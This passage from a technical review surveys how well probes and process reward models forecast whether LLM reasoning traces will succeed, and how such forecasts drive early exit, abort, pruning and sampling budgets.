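Zhang and colleagues measured calibration as well as accuracy when they probed the 8B Llama model on MATH before it stated its next intermediate answer. The ECE was highest at the first paragraph, fell sharply, and reached its minimum of 0.03 about 60% of the way to that answer. The Brier score kept improving until the end. By the decomposition above, this late improvement must come mostly from better separation of right and wrong answers, since there was almost no calibration error left.

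This curve covers only the reasoning leading up to the next answer, so it doesn't show how well a forecast of the final outcome is calibrated over a whole trace. A live monitor also can't detect when a trace is 60% of the way to the next answer.

The good calibration is a little surprising because Zhang and colleagues weighted the classes in training. On MATH, their initial ratio would have turned a 70% chance into a score of about 0.41, but they also tuned the weight, which presumably removed most of this distortion.

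Small test sets can make calibration look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues' probe for the 32B distilled model had an ECE of 0.13 on 104 intermediate answers to AIME problems. With ten equally filled bins, each would hold about ten answers, and even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of around 0.1 by chance.

### Process reward models that overestimate success

Park and colleagues compared PRM scores with measured success rates, using eight continuations from each prefix. Their main PRM was Qwen's 7B model, and six open models wrote the solutions. They then recalibrated the PRM separately for each of those six, using prefixes from 500 MATH training problems. These are some of the results, with the share of problems each policy solved in a single attempt:

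| Policy and problems | Solved in one attempt | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH-500 | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 46.6% | 0.237 | 0.152 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 | 79.9% | 0.098 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AIME | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME | 8.9% | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B, AIME | 7.8% | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B, AIME | 14.1% | 0.508 | 0.069 |

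The errors were mostly overestimates. Park and colleagues report that overestimation was worse for weaker policies and harder problems. The MATH-500 rows fit this, but on AIME the weakest policy, a 1B model, had the smallest error and the distilled reasoning models had the largest. Perhaps the 1B model makes mistakes that the PRM can detect, while the distilled models write plausible reasoning that still ends in a wrong answer.

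Some overestimation is also to be expected from Qwen's PRM, which learned to find errors rather than to estimate success.

The low errors after recalibration on AIME are weak evidence of good calibration. A forecaster that always predicted zero would have an ECE roughly equal to the policy's success rate, which is about as low as the recalibrated PRM's ECE, or lower, for five of the six policies. The recalibrated PRM is clearly better only for the distilled Qwen model (0.069 compared with about 0.14). When Park and colleagues weighted every bin equally, the error on AIME was still between 0.13 and 0.40 after recalibration. The PRM's forecasts reflected the fact that these policies usually fail on AIME, but its rarer, higher forecasts were still unreliable.

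#### Why simple corrections fall short

The simplest standard correction is *temperature scaling*, which divides the log-odds of every score by one constant $T$. This pulls scores towards 0.5 or pushes them away from it, but no positive $T$ can move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. If the PRM gives a score of 0.6 when the true chance is 0.2, temperature scaling can't lower the score below 0.5.

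Two more flexible methods are *histogram binning*, which replaces each score with the success rate of its bin, and *isotonic regression*, which fits a curve that never decreases. But both give the same corrected value to every prefix with the same score. If a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 70% chance of success on MATH problems and a 10% chance on AIME problems, no single curve is right for both. In Park and colleagues' tests, simple corrections often worked for weak policies, whose chances the process reward model (PRM) overestimated fairly consistently, but they typically failed on AIME. Fine-tuning the PRM did better because the correction can then depend on the text of the problem and solution.

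### From a probability to a number of continuations

Calibration matters most when a forecast sets a budget. For a target probability $C$ of at least one success, Park and colleagues' sampling rule from earlier becomes

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

When a prefix has a true $p$ of 0.2, 14 continuations are needed for a 95% chance that at least one is correct. If the predictor puts $p$ at 0.6, only four are sampled, and the chance that they include a correct answer is 59%.

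Even a calibrated forecast can lead to too few continuations. For example, if a predictor can't distinguish prefixes with a 10% chance of success from an equal number with a 70% chance, its calibrated forecast for all of them is 40%. The formula then gives six continuations for a 95% chance of at least one success. Six continuations almost always include a success for the better prefixes, but only 47% of the time for the worse ones, so the average is 73%.

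Park and colleagues avoid this by predicting a low estimate of the success rate as well as a middle one. They use *quantile regression*, which for a chosen level $\beta$ minimizes

$$\beta\,\max(0,\hat p - r) + (1-\beta)\,\max(0, r-\hat p),$$

where $r$ is the prediction and $\hat p$ the success rate measured from continuations. At $\beta = 0.1$, an overestimate costs nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size. The best prediction is then a number that the measured rate falls below only about 10% of the time. In the example that number is close to 0.1, and the formula gives 29 continuations.

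Noise in the measured rates makes this estimate more cautious than necessary. If every prefix in a group had a true chance of exactly 0.5, eight continuations would still produce two or fewer successes 14% of the time, so the ideal 10% estimate would be 0.25. Using 0.25 instead of 0.5 raises the number of continuations from five to 11, even though there is no uncertainty about the prefixes' true chance of success.

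Park and colleagues tested the formula with a target of 99% and a cap of 64 attempts, using forecasts made from the question alone. With the original PRM's scores, every policy averaged about one attempt per MATH-500 problem, because the PRM had no information about which policy was answering. With recalibrated forecasts, the average ranged from 15 attempts for Qwen2.5 7B to 41 for Llama 3.2 1B. The Llama model's accuracy rose from 22.8% to 46.2%, close to the 47.6% it got from 64 attempts on every problem. On AIME, the method used at least 91% of the full budget with recalibrated forecasts. Any estimated chance of success below about 7% leads to the full 64 attempts, so the method saves little when a policy nearly always fails.

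The formula only gives the chance that at least one attempt is correct. A correct attempt still has to be selected, and when a PRM does this, its ranking of the attempts matters more than its calibration. Before any correction, ReasonEval-7B, another PRM in the study, was better calibrated than Qwen's PRM. But when ReasonEval-7B chose among 64 attempts by the distilled Qwen model on MATH-500, accuracy was 62.8%, below the 75.6% from a single attempt. With Qwen's PRM choosing, accuracy was 86.4%.

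Park and colleagues also prove that their method succeeds with probability at least $C(1-\tilde\beta)$, where $C$ is the target and the lower estimate is too high for at most a share $\tilde\beta$ of prefixes. With $C = 0.99$ and $\tilde\beta = 0.1$, the bound is 89%. The proof assumes unlimited attempts and a perfect way of choosing among them. The guarantee is an average over prefixes like those in the validation data, so a predictor calibrated on MATH has no such guarantee on AIME.

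### Predicting a range of probabilities

Quantile regression has two drawbacks. You have to choose the levels before training, and the predictions can cross, so that the 60% estimate is lower than the 50% one. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids both by using *optimal transport*. In one dimension, optimal transport matches the lowest values of one distribution to the lowest values of another, and so on up to the highest, which is also how a quantile function works. The network builds a convex function from the PRM's hidden state and uses that function's slope as the prediction. The slope of a convex function never decreases, so the estimates can't cross, and you can choose any level after training.

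With the full range available, you can average the chance of success over it instead of relying on one cautious estimate. For the mixed group of prefixes above, it takes 22 continuations for this average to reach 95%, compared with six using the mean and 29 using the low estimate.

The measured calibration is mixed. These are ECEs for Qwen's 7B PRM:

| Policy and problems | Original scores | Quantile regression | Optimal transport |
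|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH | 0.440 | 0.384 | 0.077 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MATH | 0.283 | 0.048 | 0.131 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.171 | 0.087 | 0.028 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AIME | 0.575 | 0.514 | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME | 0.564 | 0.473 | 0.301 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B, AIME | 0.770 | 0.433 | 0.423 |

Optimal transport usually did best, but the MATH figures include the problems used to fit both methods, so they probably overstate how well both work. On AIME, the error after optimal transport was still between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of the six policies, and nearly all of it came from overestimation. For policies that solve fewer than 15% of the problems, always predicting zero would be much better calibrated.

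The comparison also doesn't show that optimal transport beats Park and colleagues' method. Ma and colleagues fitted their quantile regression as a single layer on fixed hidden states, whereas Park and colleagues also adjusted the PRM itself. For the distilled Qwen model on AIME, the ECE after recalibration was 0.069 in Park and colleagues' evaluation and 0.433 in Ma and colleagues'. The two evaluations must differ in other ways, because the ECEs before recalibration don't match either (0.508 and 0.770).

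Ma and colleagues note that their method depends on the PRM ranking prefixes well. When ReasonEval scored Qwen2.5 7B's solutions on MATH, the method worsened the Brier score from 0.143 to 0.216.

#### Learning how reliable a score is

The PRM by Li and colleagues that trains on counts of successful continuations also predicts a range, described by a mean $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$. Its standard deviation is

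$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

The concentration $\kappa$ distinguishes two situations that would both get an ordinary score of 0.5. If $\kappa$ is very large, the PRM puts nearly all its probability on success rates near 0.5 for the policy from this prefix, and five continuations are enough for a 95% chance of at least one success. If $\kappa = 2$, every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The chance that $n$ continuations all fail is then $1/(n+1)$, so a 95% chance of at least one success takes 19 continuations.

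Li and colleagues add a penalty equal to the gap between $\mu$ and the measured success rate, multiplied by the concentration $\kappa$. The penalty discourages high confidence in wrong predictions, and it raised accuracy in choosing among 16 solutions by about one percentage point on average. However, even when $\mu$ is right, the measured rate differs from the true rate by chance, and the difference is larger when the true rate is near 0.5. The penalty therefore also lowers $\kappa$ for prefixes with success rates near 0.5, regardless of the PRM's uncertainty about them.

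Their tests of the concentration are mostly indirect. They used it to decide which solutions needed more computation, and compared it with the cruder measure $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ from a standard PRM. On MathVision, a set of maths problems with images, the learned measure gave 26.0% accuracy and the cruder one 22.4%, and the learned measure used 21% fewer tokens. But the two versions also used differently trained PRMs, so some of the gain may come from better estimates of the mean. Using the new PRM with a fixed concentration would have isolated the effect of the learned concentration.

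### Guarantees for a whole prefix

Another approach leaves the scores uncalibrated and calibrates the decision made from them. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* with a method they call CROP. Given a finished trace with a risk score for each step, CROP keeps the longest opening stretch in which every score is at or below a threshold. The aim is to keep as much reasoning as possible while limiting how often the kept part contains an error.

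In one GSM8K example from the CROP paper, a model has to find the share of water cards in a collection after someone loses eight cards and buys 14 others. Its first two steps are right, but the third doesn't subtract the eight lost cards. That step gets a risk score of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so CROP keeps only the first two. Another model continues from those steps and reaches the correct answer, 33%.

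To set the threshold, you need $n$ traces with labelled errors that played no part in training the scores. For each candidate threshold, count the traces whose kept part would contain an error. Then choose the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of such traces}}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the risk you will accept. With 300 traces and $\alpha = 0.05$, at most 14 may fail. If a new trace comes from the same source as the labelled ones, it is equally likely to take any place when all 301 are ranked by the threshold at which they first fail. The chance that the kept part of the new trace contains an error is therefore at most 5%. This holds however poor the risk scores are, although poor scores lead to shorter prefixes.

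The guarantee covers the average over all traces, including those with no errors, so the base-rate problem recurs here. When errors are rare enough, a method can satisfy the guarantee without detecting any. In Cheung and colleagues' arithmetic and GSM8K data, 402 of 2,819 traces (14.3%) contained an error. CROP could keep an error in 35% of those flawed traces and still meet a target of 5% average risk. On a set of Boolean logic problems, only 1.8% of traces contained an error, so CROP could keep every trace in full and still meet the target.

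The guarantee also does not hold separately for each kind of trace. Cheung and colleagues found that risk tended to be higher on the longest traces and harder problems, which are often the ones people most want to monitor. Separate thresholds for groups chosen in advance would help if each group has enough labelled traces. A change of task or model can also break the guarantee.

CROP also doesn't predict whether the final answer will be correct. It controls the chance that a certified prefix contains an error the annotators marked, and the reasoning can still fail after an error-free prefix. In five of the eight combinations of model and dataset tested, continuing from the certified prefix gave better final answers than any of three alternatives, which were starting again from the question, using the whole trace, and keeping the trace only if all of it passed.

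Cheung and colleagues also found that the method that ranked steps best didn't always certify the longest prefixes. On GSM8K, adding other features to Qwen's PRM raised its AUROC for finding wrong steps, but the PRM alone kept more of each trace at the same risk. A single high score on a sound early step ends the prefix but hardly affects an AUROC computed over all steps.

### Updating a belief as the text arrives

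The methods so far mostly score each prefix separately. Song and colleagues instead carry a belief forward and revise it as the trace grows. Their tracker assumes that the reasoning is always in one of two hidden states, reliable or unreliable, and works as follows:

1. **Observe.** At each checkpoint, extract something from the text so far, such as a confidence score or whether the model has just corrected itself.
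2. **Look up the evidence.** Use other traces with known outcomes to estimate how common that observation is in each state. Song and colleagues label every prefix with its trace's final outcome to do this.
3. **Allow for a change of state.** Adjust the previous belief for the chance that sound reasoning has gone wrong or that faulty reasoning has recovered.
4. **Update.** Multiply the adjusted belief in each state by the likelihood of the observation in that state, then rescale so that the two add up to 1.

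For example, suppose the belief in the reliable state is 0.60, and between checkpoints there is a 5% chance of going wrong and a 10% chance of recovering. The adjusted belief is $0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.10 = 0.61$. If the next confidence score is low, and low scores are twice as common in the unreliable state, the odds of 0.61 to 0.39 halve and the belief falls to 0.44.

Allowing for changes of state also limits the error from counting the same evidence repeatedly. Neighbouring prefixes share most of their text, so their observations overlap, but the update counts each one as new. Without the change-of-state step, twenty observations that each favour the reliable state by 1.5 to 1 would raise a belief from 0.50 to 0.9997. With the step used in this example, the belief levels off at about 0.92.

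The belief moved from 0.60 to 0.61 before the tracker received any new input, whereas an ideal forecast of the outcome would change only with new information. The belief is the probability that the trace is currently in the reliable state, and it must be converted to give a probability of success. If 85% of traces in the reliable state succeed and 20% of those in the unreliable state do, a belief of 0.90 corresponds to a 78.5% chance of success. Song and colleagues use the belief directly by default and describe it as a reliability score that isn't always well calibrated.

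#### Better probabilities without better rankings

Song and colleagues ran the tracker on a single confidence score and then on richer evidence, including words that signal checking or correction and clusters of similar hidden states. In the table, a negative Brier change is an improvement over a moving average of the raw score. The AUROC columns give the gap to the best of several simple baselines, some of which also used prefix length. RIMO-N is a set of olympiad problems.

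| Policy and problems | Brier change, score only | AUROC gap, score only | AUROC gap, best richer evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B, hardest MATH-500 level | −0.156 | +0.017 | +0.110 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B, GSM8K | −0.010 | −0.007 | +0.077 |
| Qwen3-14B, RIMO-N | −0.133 | −0.065 | +0.074 |
| Qwen3-14B, hardest MATH-500 level | −0.123 | −0.024 | −0.021 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B, AIME 2025 | −0.182 | −0.107 | −0.004 |

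Tracking a single score improved the probabilities much more reliably than it improved the ranking. Better rankings required other evidence, and even with it they didn't beat the baselines on AIME or for Qwen3-14B on MATH-500. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, though, and in one comparison the 95% interval for the difference in AUROC ran from −0.28 to +0.36.

The tracker had better Brier scores than the moving average partly because the moving average was never calibrated against outcomes. In several settings, the tracker's advantage over a calibrated version of the latest score was smaller or absent.

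The ranking gains also shrink when Song and colleagues compare the tracker with a classifier trained on the same scores, prefix lengths and text markers but without belief tracking. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, the best version of the tracker still led by 0.069 when it used text markers. On RIMO-N with the 14B distilled model, the best version led by 0.023, but a version fixed in advance trailed by 0.102. Much of the benefit there seems to come from the evidence rather than from updating a belief over time.

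On the hardest MATH-500 problems, a tracker that combined scores with other evidence improved with more of the trace. Its AUROC was 0.500 after 5% of the trace, 0.586 after 25%, 0.733 after 75% and 0.786 at the end. The raw confidence score ended at 0.503, no better than chance. On RIMO-N, the same kind of tracker stayed weak or got worse as the trace went on.

Song and colleagues compared the tracker's beliefs with success rates from sampled continuations, using 120 prefixes in each of three settings and four continuations per prefix. The beliefs had better Brier scores than the raw scores in all three settings. But on RIMO-N with the 14B distilled model, 33% of the continuations succeeded, so always predicting 0.33 would have given a Brier score of at most 0.222, better than the tracker's 0.247.

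## Using the forecast to stop, abandon or restart a trace

A forecast saves compute only if software acts on it. Software can do three things with an unfinished trace other than let it run, and each depends on a different comparison:

| Decision | What to compare | Costly mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Early exit: accept the current answer | The chance that the forced answer is right, with $V$ | Accepting a wrong answer that the model would have corrected |
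| Early abort: give up and use a fallback | $V$, with the worth of the fallback | Losing a run that would have succeeded |
| Restart: discard the trace and try again | $V$ per remaining token, with the success rate per token of a new attempt | Throwing away useful work |

The fallback might be a stronger model, a person, or an admission that the model doesn't know. A high $V$ isn't a reason to stop early, because success may depend on reasoning the model has yet to write.

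The restart comparison applies when you can recognize a correct answer and keep trying until you get one. Suppose a new attempt takes 10,000 tokens and succeeds 60% of the time, which is 0.06 successes per thousand tokens. A prefix with $V = 0.3$ is less likely to succeed, but if it needs only 2,000 more tokens, continuing yields 0.15 successes per thousand and is better than restarting. If it needs 8,000 more, continuing yields less than 0.04 and restarting is better. Manvi and colleagues use a self-evaluation question about whether a restart would do better, which doesn't account for the number of tokens each option needs.

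### Stopping when the fallback is worth more

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) analyses aborting a trace early. A correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer 0, and the fallback a fixed amount $r$ between 0 and 1. Its rule stops a trace the first time $V$ falls below $r$. For example, if handing a question to a person is worth 0.4, a trace with $V = 0.39$ should stop.

They prove that this rule never does worse, on average, than letting every trace finish, because it intervenes only where continuing is worth less than $r$, and intervening yields $r$. It does strictly better if the policy can reach a prefix with $V$ below $r$.

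The comparison with a check at one fixed point is less clear-cut. Suppose a rival rule checks $V$ only once, after $k$ tokens. If $V$ has stayed at or above $r$ until then, the value-threshold rule does at least as well, because it can still stop the trace later. But if it has already stopped the trace, it may have given up too soon, since $V$ could have recovered by token $k$. The average loss from this is at most

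$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\tau < k\}\,\max(0,\,V(s_k) - r)\big],$$

where $\tau$ is the point at which the value-threshold rule stops. Davidov and colleagues call this the recovery surplus. It is zero when the rival checks before the first token, so the value threshold always does at least as well as a decision based on the question alone. For later checks, their guarantee requires that a prefix below $r$ can't climb back above it by token $k$.

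In the earlier example with steps A and B, the value-threshold rule can stop too early because it ignores the chance that the trace will recover. $V$ starts at 0.5, then moves to 0.8 after step A, which has probability 0.4, or to 0.3 after step B, which has probability 0.6. If the fallback is worth 0.55, the rule stops immediately and yields 0.55. Waiting one step and using the fallback only after step B has an expected value of $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.55 = 0.65$.

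Waiting until the end would do better still if you could then recognize the right answers and use the fallback for the rest. You would get $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.55 = 0.775$. With perfect forecasts and no penalty for using tokens, there is never a reason to stop early. Aborting early is therefore useful only for saving tokens, and the objective in the proofs does not include token use. A simple correction is to subtract a penalty for the remaining tokens from $V$ before comparing it with $r$.

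Davidov and colleagues also bound the gain from the rule. A trace stops when $V$ first drops below $r$, so $V$ was at least $r$ one token earlier. The gain therefore can't exceed that one-token drop. If $V$ never moves by more than 0.02 per token, stopping half of all traces partway through adds at most 0.01 to the average worth. Larger gains require sudden drops, as in the $\sin^2 x = 0$ trace, or questions where $V$ is below $r$ from the start.

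#### Results with an estimated value

These proofs assume a perfect value function. In the experiments, Davidov and colleagues estimated $V$ with a small network that read the model's last-layer hidden states at every token. They set the threshold on held-out traces so that a chosen share of traces would stop. The table shows accuracy on the problems the model still answered when it abstained on 90% of OlympiadBench:

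| Policy | No abstention | Best method using only the question | Best check after 100 tokens | Value threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

To reach this accuracy, the models give up most of the correct answers they would otherwise have produced. Out of 1,000 problems, Phi-3 would answer 100 and get 64 right, compared with 160 if it answered everything, so it loses 60% of its correct answers. Qwen loses 79%. This trade-off makes sense if wrong answers are harmful and the fallback is good, but not if the goal is to solve as many problems as possible.

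The comparison also gives the value threshold an advantage, because it checks the traces it keeps at every token, including those of the final answer, while the other methods use at most 100 tokens. Comparing it with a check on the finished answer would be a fairer test of accuracy, although such a check would save no tokens.

Many of the early stops probably reflect the question more than the attempt, because they came before much reasoning had appeared. On GSM8K, with 60% to 80% abstention, the median trace stopped after 9 to 14 tokens. At 10% abstention, the rule saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as deciding from the question alone, and at 90% abstention it saved 92% to 95% as many.

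If you choose the threshold by the share of traces you want to stop, only the ranking of the traces matters. If you instead set $r$ to the actual value of your fallback, the estimates have to be calibrated. Davidov and colleagues found some miscalibration in all four combinations of model and dataset.

### Errors add up over repeated checks

A monitor that checks often has more chances to stop a good run. If each check wrongly stops 2% of good runs and the errors are independent, 20 checks stop

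$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

of them. The total is only 2% if every check would stop the same runs, but 40% if each stops a different 2%. Errors at neighbouring prefixes are usually correlated, so you can't work out the total from the error rate of a single check. To keep the total at 5% with 20 independent checks, each one could stop only about 0.26% of good runs.

The solution is to measure the error of the whole procedure by running complete traces through every check and counting how many that reached a correct answer would have been stopped.

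In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) stop runs that look likely to fail in agents, which are models that act in an environment over several rounds. They tested three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on crafting items in a text game, TextCraft, and buying products in a simulated shop, WebShop, with 800 runs for each combination of model and environment. After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe computed a failure score from the model's hidden state, and the run was stopped if the score was too high. They aimed to save as many tokens as possible while keeping a target share of the runs that would have succeeded, a share they call recall.

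They build this series of checks, or *cascade*, as follows:

1. **Set each threshold.** Choose the share of successful runs that each round must let through, and use labelled runs to find a threshold that meets it with 95% confidence.
2. **Search.** Try 46,656 combinations of these shares on a separate set of tasks.
3. **Select.** Among combinations whose overall recall beats the target by at least two percentage points, take the one that saves the most tokens.
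4. **Certify, if you need a guarantee.** Freeze the cascade and measure its recall once on new runs.

The table gives the share of tokens saved. The single check uses whichever round worked best on the validation tasks.

| Environment and model | Single check, 90% recall | Cascade, 90% recall | Cascade, 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama 3.2 3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
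| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama 3.2 3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

At 90% recall, the cascade saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much as the best single check, though the largest ratio arose where the single check saved almost nothing. The savings depended heavily on how the allowed errors were divided between rounds. Using the same share at every round saved at most 8.3%. In WebShop, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B had an AUROC of 0.591 after one round and 0.896 after three, so strict early checks would have lost many good runs for little benefit.

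Average recall stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the target in these two environments, but that isn't a guarantee. In a third environment, ALFWorld, the cascade for Qwen2.5-7B had 94.3% recall against a target of 95%. Certifying 98% recall takes 149 successful runs, and certifying 99% takes 299, even if the cascade loses none of them. With 114 successful runs, a certificate for 90% recall allows at most five losses.

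### Exiting once the answer has settled

The same principle works for early exit. The probe by Zhang and colleagues saved 24% of tokens on MATH by exiting at a confident answer, but they set no formal limit on how often it would exit wrongly. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) add such a limit in *Thought calibration*. They start with a strict threshold and lower it step by step until the calibration data can no longer rule out an error rate above the chosen level. Because they test the complete stopping rule, the result accounts for repeated checks.

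They tried two main targets for the probe: whether the forced answer was correct, and whether it matched the answer the model would give with its full budget, which they call consistency. The correctness probe was overconfident, and they attribute this to problems that the model can't solve at any length. On those problems, a consistency probe can still detect that the answer has stopped changing.

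In one example, the model reached the right answer at step 38 of 48, where the estimated consistency was 0.717. The estimate fell to 0.479 as the model rechecked its work, then rose to 0.985 when the model returned to the same answer at step 41.

Wu and colleagues trained and calibrated the probes on s1K-1.1, a set of difficult mathematics and science questions with traces by DeepSeek-R1. On held-out questions from the same set, three models of 32 to 70 billion parameters kept their accuracy with up to 60% fewer reasoning tokens. But the test had only 50 questions, so a loss of several percentage points could easily go unnoticed. On AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500, the 32B distilled Qwen model used at most 20% fewer tokens, and on MATH-500 the method only matched a fixed token limit.

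On GPQA-Diamond, the method tended to cut more from long traces and from traces on questions the model would get wrong anyway. This saves compute, but the user still gets a wrong answer, with no sign that the model was stuck. Aborting early would have sent the question to the fallback.

#### Tokens saved and time saved

Checking also takes time. In *SpecExit*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested DEER, which repeatedly asks the model for a trial answer and stops the reasoning if the model gives that answer a high probability. With Qwen3-4B-Thinking on GSM8K, DEER cut tokens by 32% but increased total running time by 48%. On AIME, it cut tokens by 9%, but accuracy fell from 86.7% to 70.0%. Some of that drop may be noise, because a method that speeds up generation without changing the model's output distribution scored 80.0%.

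SpecExit decides when to stop without generating trial answers. It builds on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. The draft model also predicts whether the reasoning can stop, which adds almost no computation. On GSM8K, SpecExit cut tokens by 54% and running time by 51%, while accuracy fell from 95.3% to 93.8%.

### Pruning parallel attempts by token confidence

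When a model makes many attempts at one problem and takes a majority vote, it can abandon weak attempts and rely on the others. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, do this without training a predictor. Their method, DeepConf, measures confidence at token $i$ from the probabilities $P_i(j)$ of the $k$ most likely tokens:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P_i(j).$$

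This measure is high when one token dominates, because the other tokens then have very small probabilities. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31.

DeepConf averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. For each problem, it first completes 16 traces and records the lowest window average in each. It uses these values to set a cut-off, then stops any later trace that falls below it. The lenient version sets the cut-off so that about 90% of the first 16 traces would pass, and the strict version so that about 10% would. The strict cut-off therefore depends on only one or two traces. Completed traces vote on the answer, weighted by their confidence, and sampling ends once a large enough share of the vote agrees.

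The cut-off is specific to each problem, so the method can't succeed just by recognizing hard problems. The cut-off also accounts for repeated checks, because it uses the lowest score over a whole trace. Longer traces have more windows that could score low, so a low score may partly reflect length. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) reports that, on one AIME problem, wrong traces by Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 42,500 tokens and correct ones averaged 35,300.

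Fu and colleagues report using up to 84.7% fewer tokens than a standard vote, with accuracy at least as good. They also filtered completed traces, which shows more clearly when confidence helps. That test used 512 traces per problem and measured each trace's average confidence over its last 2,048 tokens.

| Policy and problems | Majority vote | Keep the top 90% | Keep the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
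| R1-distilled Qwen3 8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| R1-distilled Qwen3 8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Keeping the most confident 90% of traces barely changes the vote, while keeping only the top 10% can help a lot but hurts when those traces share a wrong answer.

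Later comparisons found smaller benefits. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used 128 traces per question and found that filters like DeepConf's hardly changed the majority vote, except when they kept only the top 10% of traces. Keeping 10% leaves about 13 votes out of 128, compared with 51 out of 512. In two of the settings that Iwase and colleagues tested, accuracy was 61.4% and 82.3% with the top 10% of traces, and 73.7% and 90.3%, respectively, with the top 90%.

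Other methods prune traces using different signals. *Hidden States as Early Signals* trains a scorer on hidden states because models can be confident and wrong. *DeepPrune* (2025) removes traces that duplicate others. *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (2026) also trains a pruner on internal signals, and argues that a trace with a flawed beginning rarely recovers. Phan and colleagues found conflicting evidence when they inserted errors and measured high recovery rates, although a model's own errors are probably harder to fix than inserted ones. Aggressive pruning is safe only if recovery is rare for the policy and problems in question.

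#### Choosing an attempt after 32 tokens

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, choose one of 64 attempts after only 32 tokens. They record which neurons are active in each attempt, then pick one that activates few neurons or resembles the other attempts. They tested four ways of choosing on three models. In all 12 combinations, accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 was 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the average across attempts. On GPQA-Diamond it was higher in only four of the 12.

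AIME has 60 problems over the two years, so a gain of five points is three problems. The reported saving of about 98% of tokens is relative to finishing all 64 attempts. Finishing only one attempt, chosen at random, would save slightly more. Majority voting, which requires finishing all 64, scored 86.7% on AIME with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, while the attempts chosen early scored 80.0% to 81.7%.

### When predicting difficulty is enough

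Some decisions come before there is any attempt to judge. Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, tested whether methods designed for early exit could decide in advance if a model should reason at length. The alternative was to insert a ready-made statement that the thinking was finished, so that the model would answer directly. These are some of the results for the distilled Qwen 7B model:

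| Rule | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | GPQA-Diamond accuracy | GPQA-Diamond tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reason | 93.0% | 4,100 | 47.5% | 8,447 |
| Never reason | 78.0% | 781 | 19.2% | 688 |
| Ask the model how confident it is | 82.6% | 1,776 | 29.3% | 4,093 |
| Probe on hidden states | 92.2% | 3,950 | 47.0% | 8,190 |
| Uncertainty of a trial answer | 92.6% | 3,871 | 48.0% | 6,693 |

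Asking the model for its confidence worked about as well as skipping reasoning at random. This method skipped reasoning on 54.5% of GPQA-Diamond questions, and skipping the same share at random would have given about 32% accuracy. The methods based on internal signals kept their accuracy mainly by skipping few questions. Tan and colleagues chose the thresholds for these methods by hand to get the best results, so the figures are optimistic.

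The task is hard partly because difficulty alone doesn't determine the right choice. Reasoning adds nothing on questions the model would get right without it or wrong even with it, so the predictor has to estimate the difference between the model's success rates with and without reasoning.

Knowing a problem's difficulty can be enough for other kinds of routing, such as sending questions a model will probably fail to a stronger one. This doesn't require information about a particular attempt. In the earlier example with two problems, nine of ten attempts succeed on the easier problem and one of ten on the harder. The score only identifies the problem, but that is enough to decide which one to send to the stronger model.

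If software aborts every attempt at the harder problem, it avoids finishing half the attempts and raises accuracy among completed attempts from 50% to 90%. It also keeps nine of the ten successes, which would meet a 90% recall target without reading any of the attempts. But it discards the only success on the harder problem, and the score is still useless for choosing between attempts at the same problem.

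Ruan and colleagues suggest spending the tokens saved by stopping runs early on retries, but they didn't test this. Their probes compare runs across different tasks, and on TextCraft the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B was already 0.86 after one round, so task difficulty could account for much of the signal. Comparing successful and failed runs of the same task would show whether retries are likely to help.

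## Where predictors go wrong on individual traces

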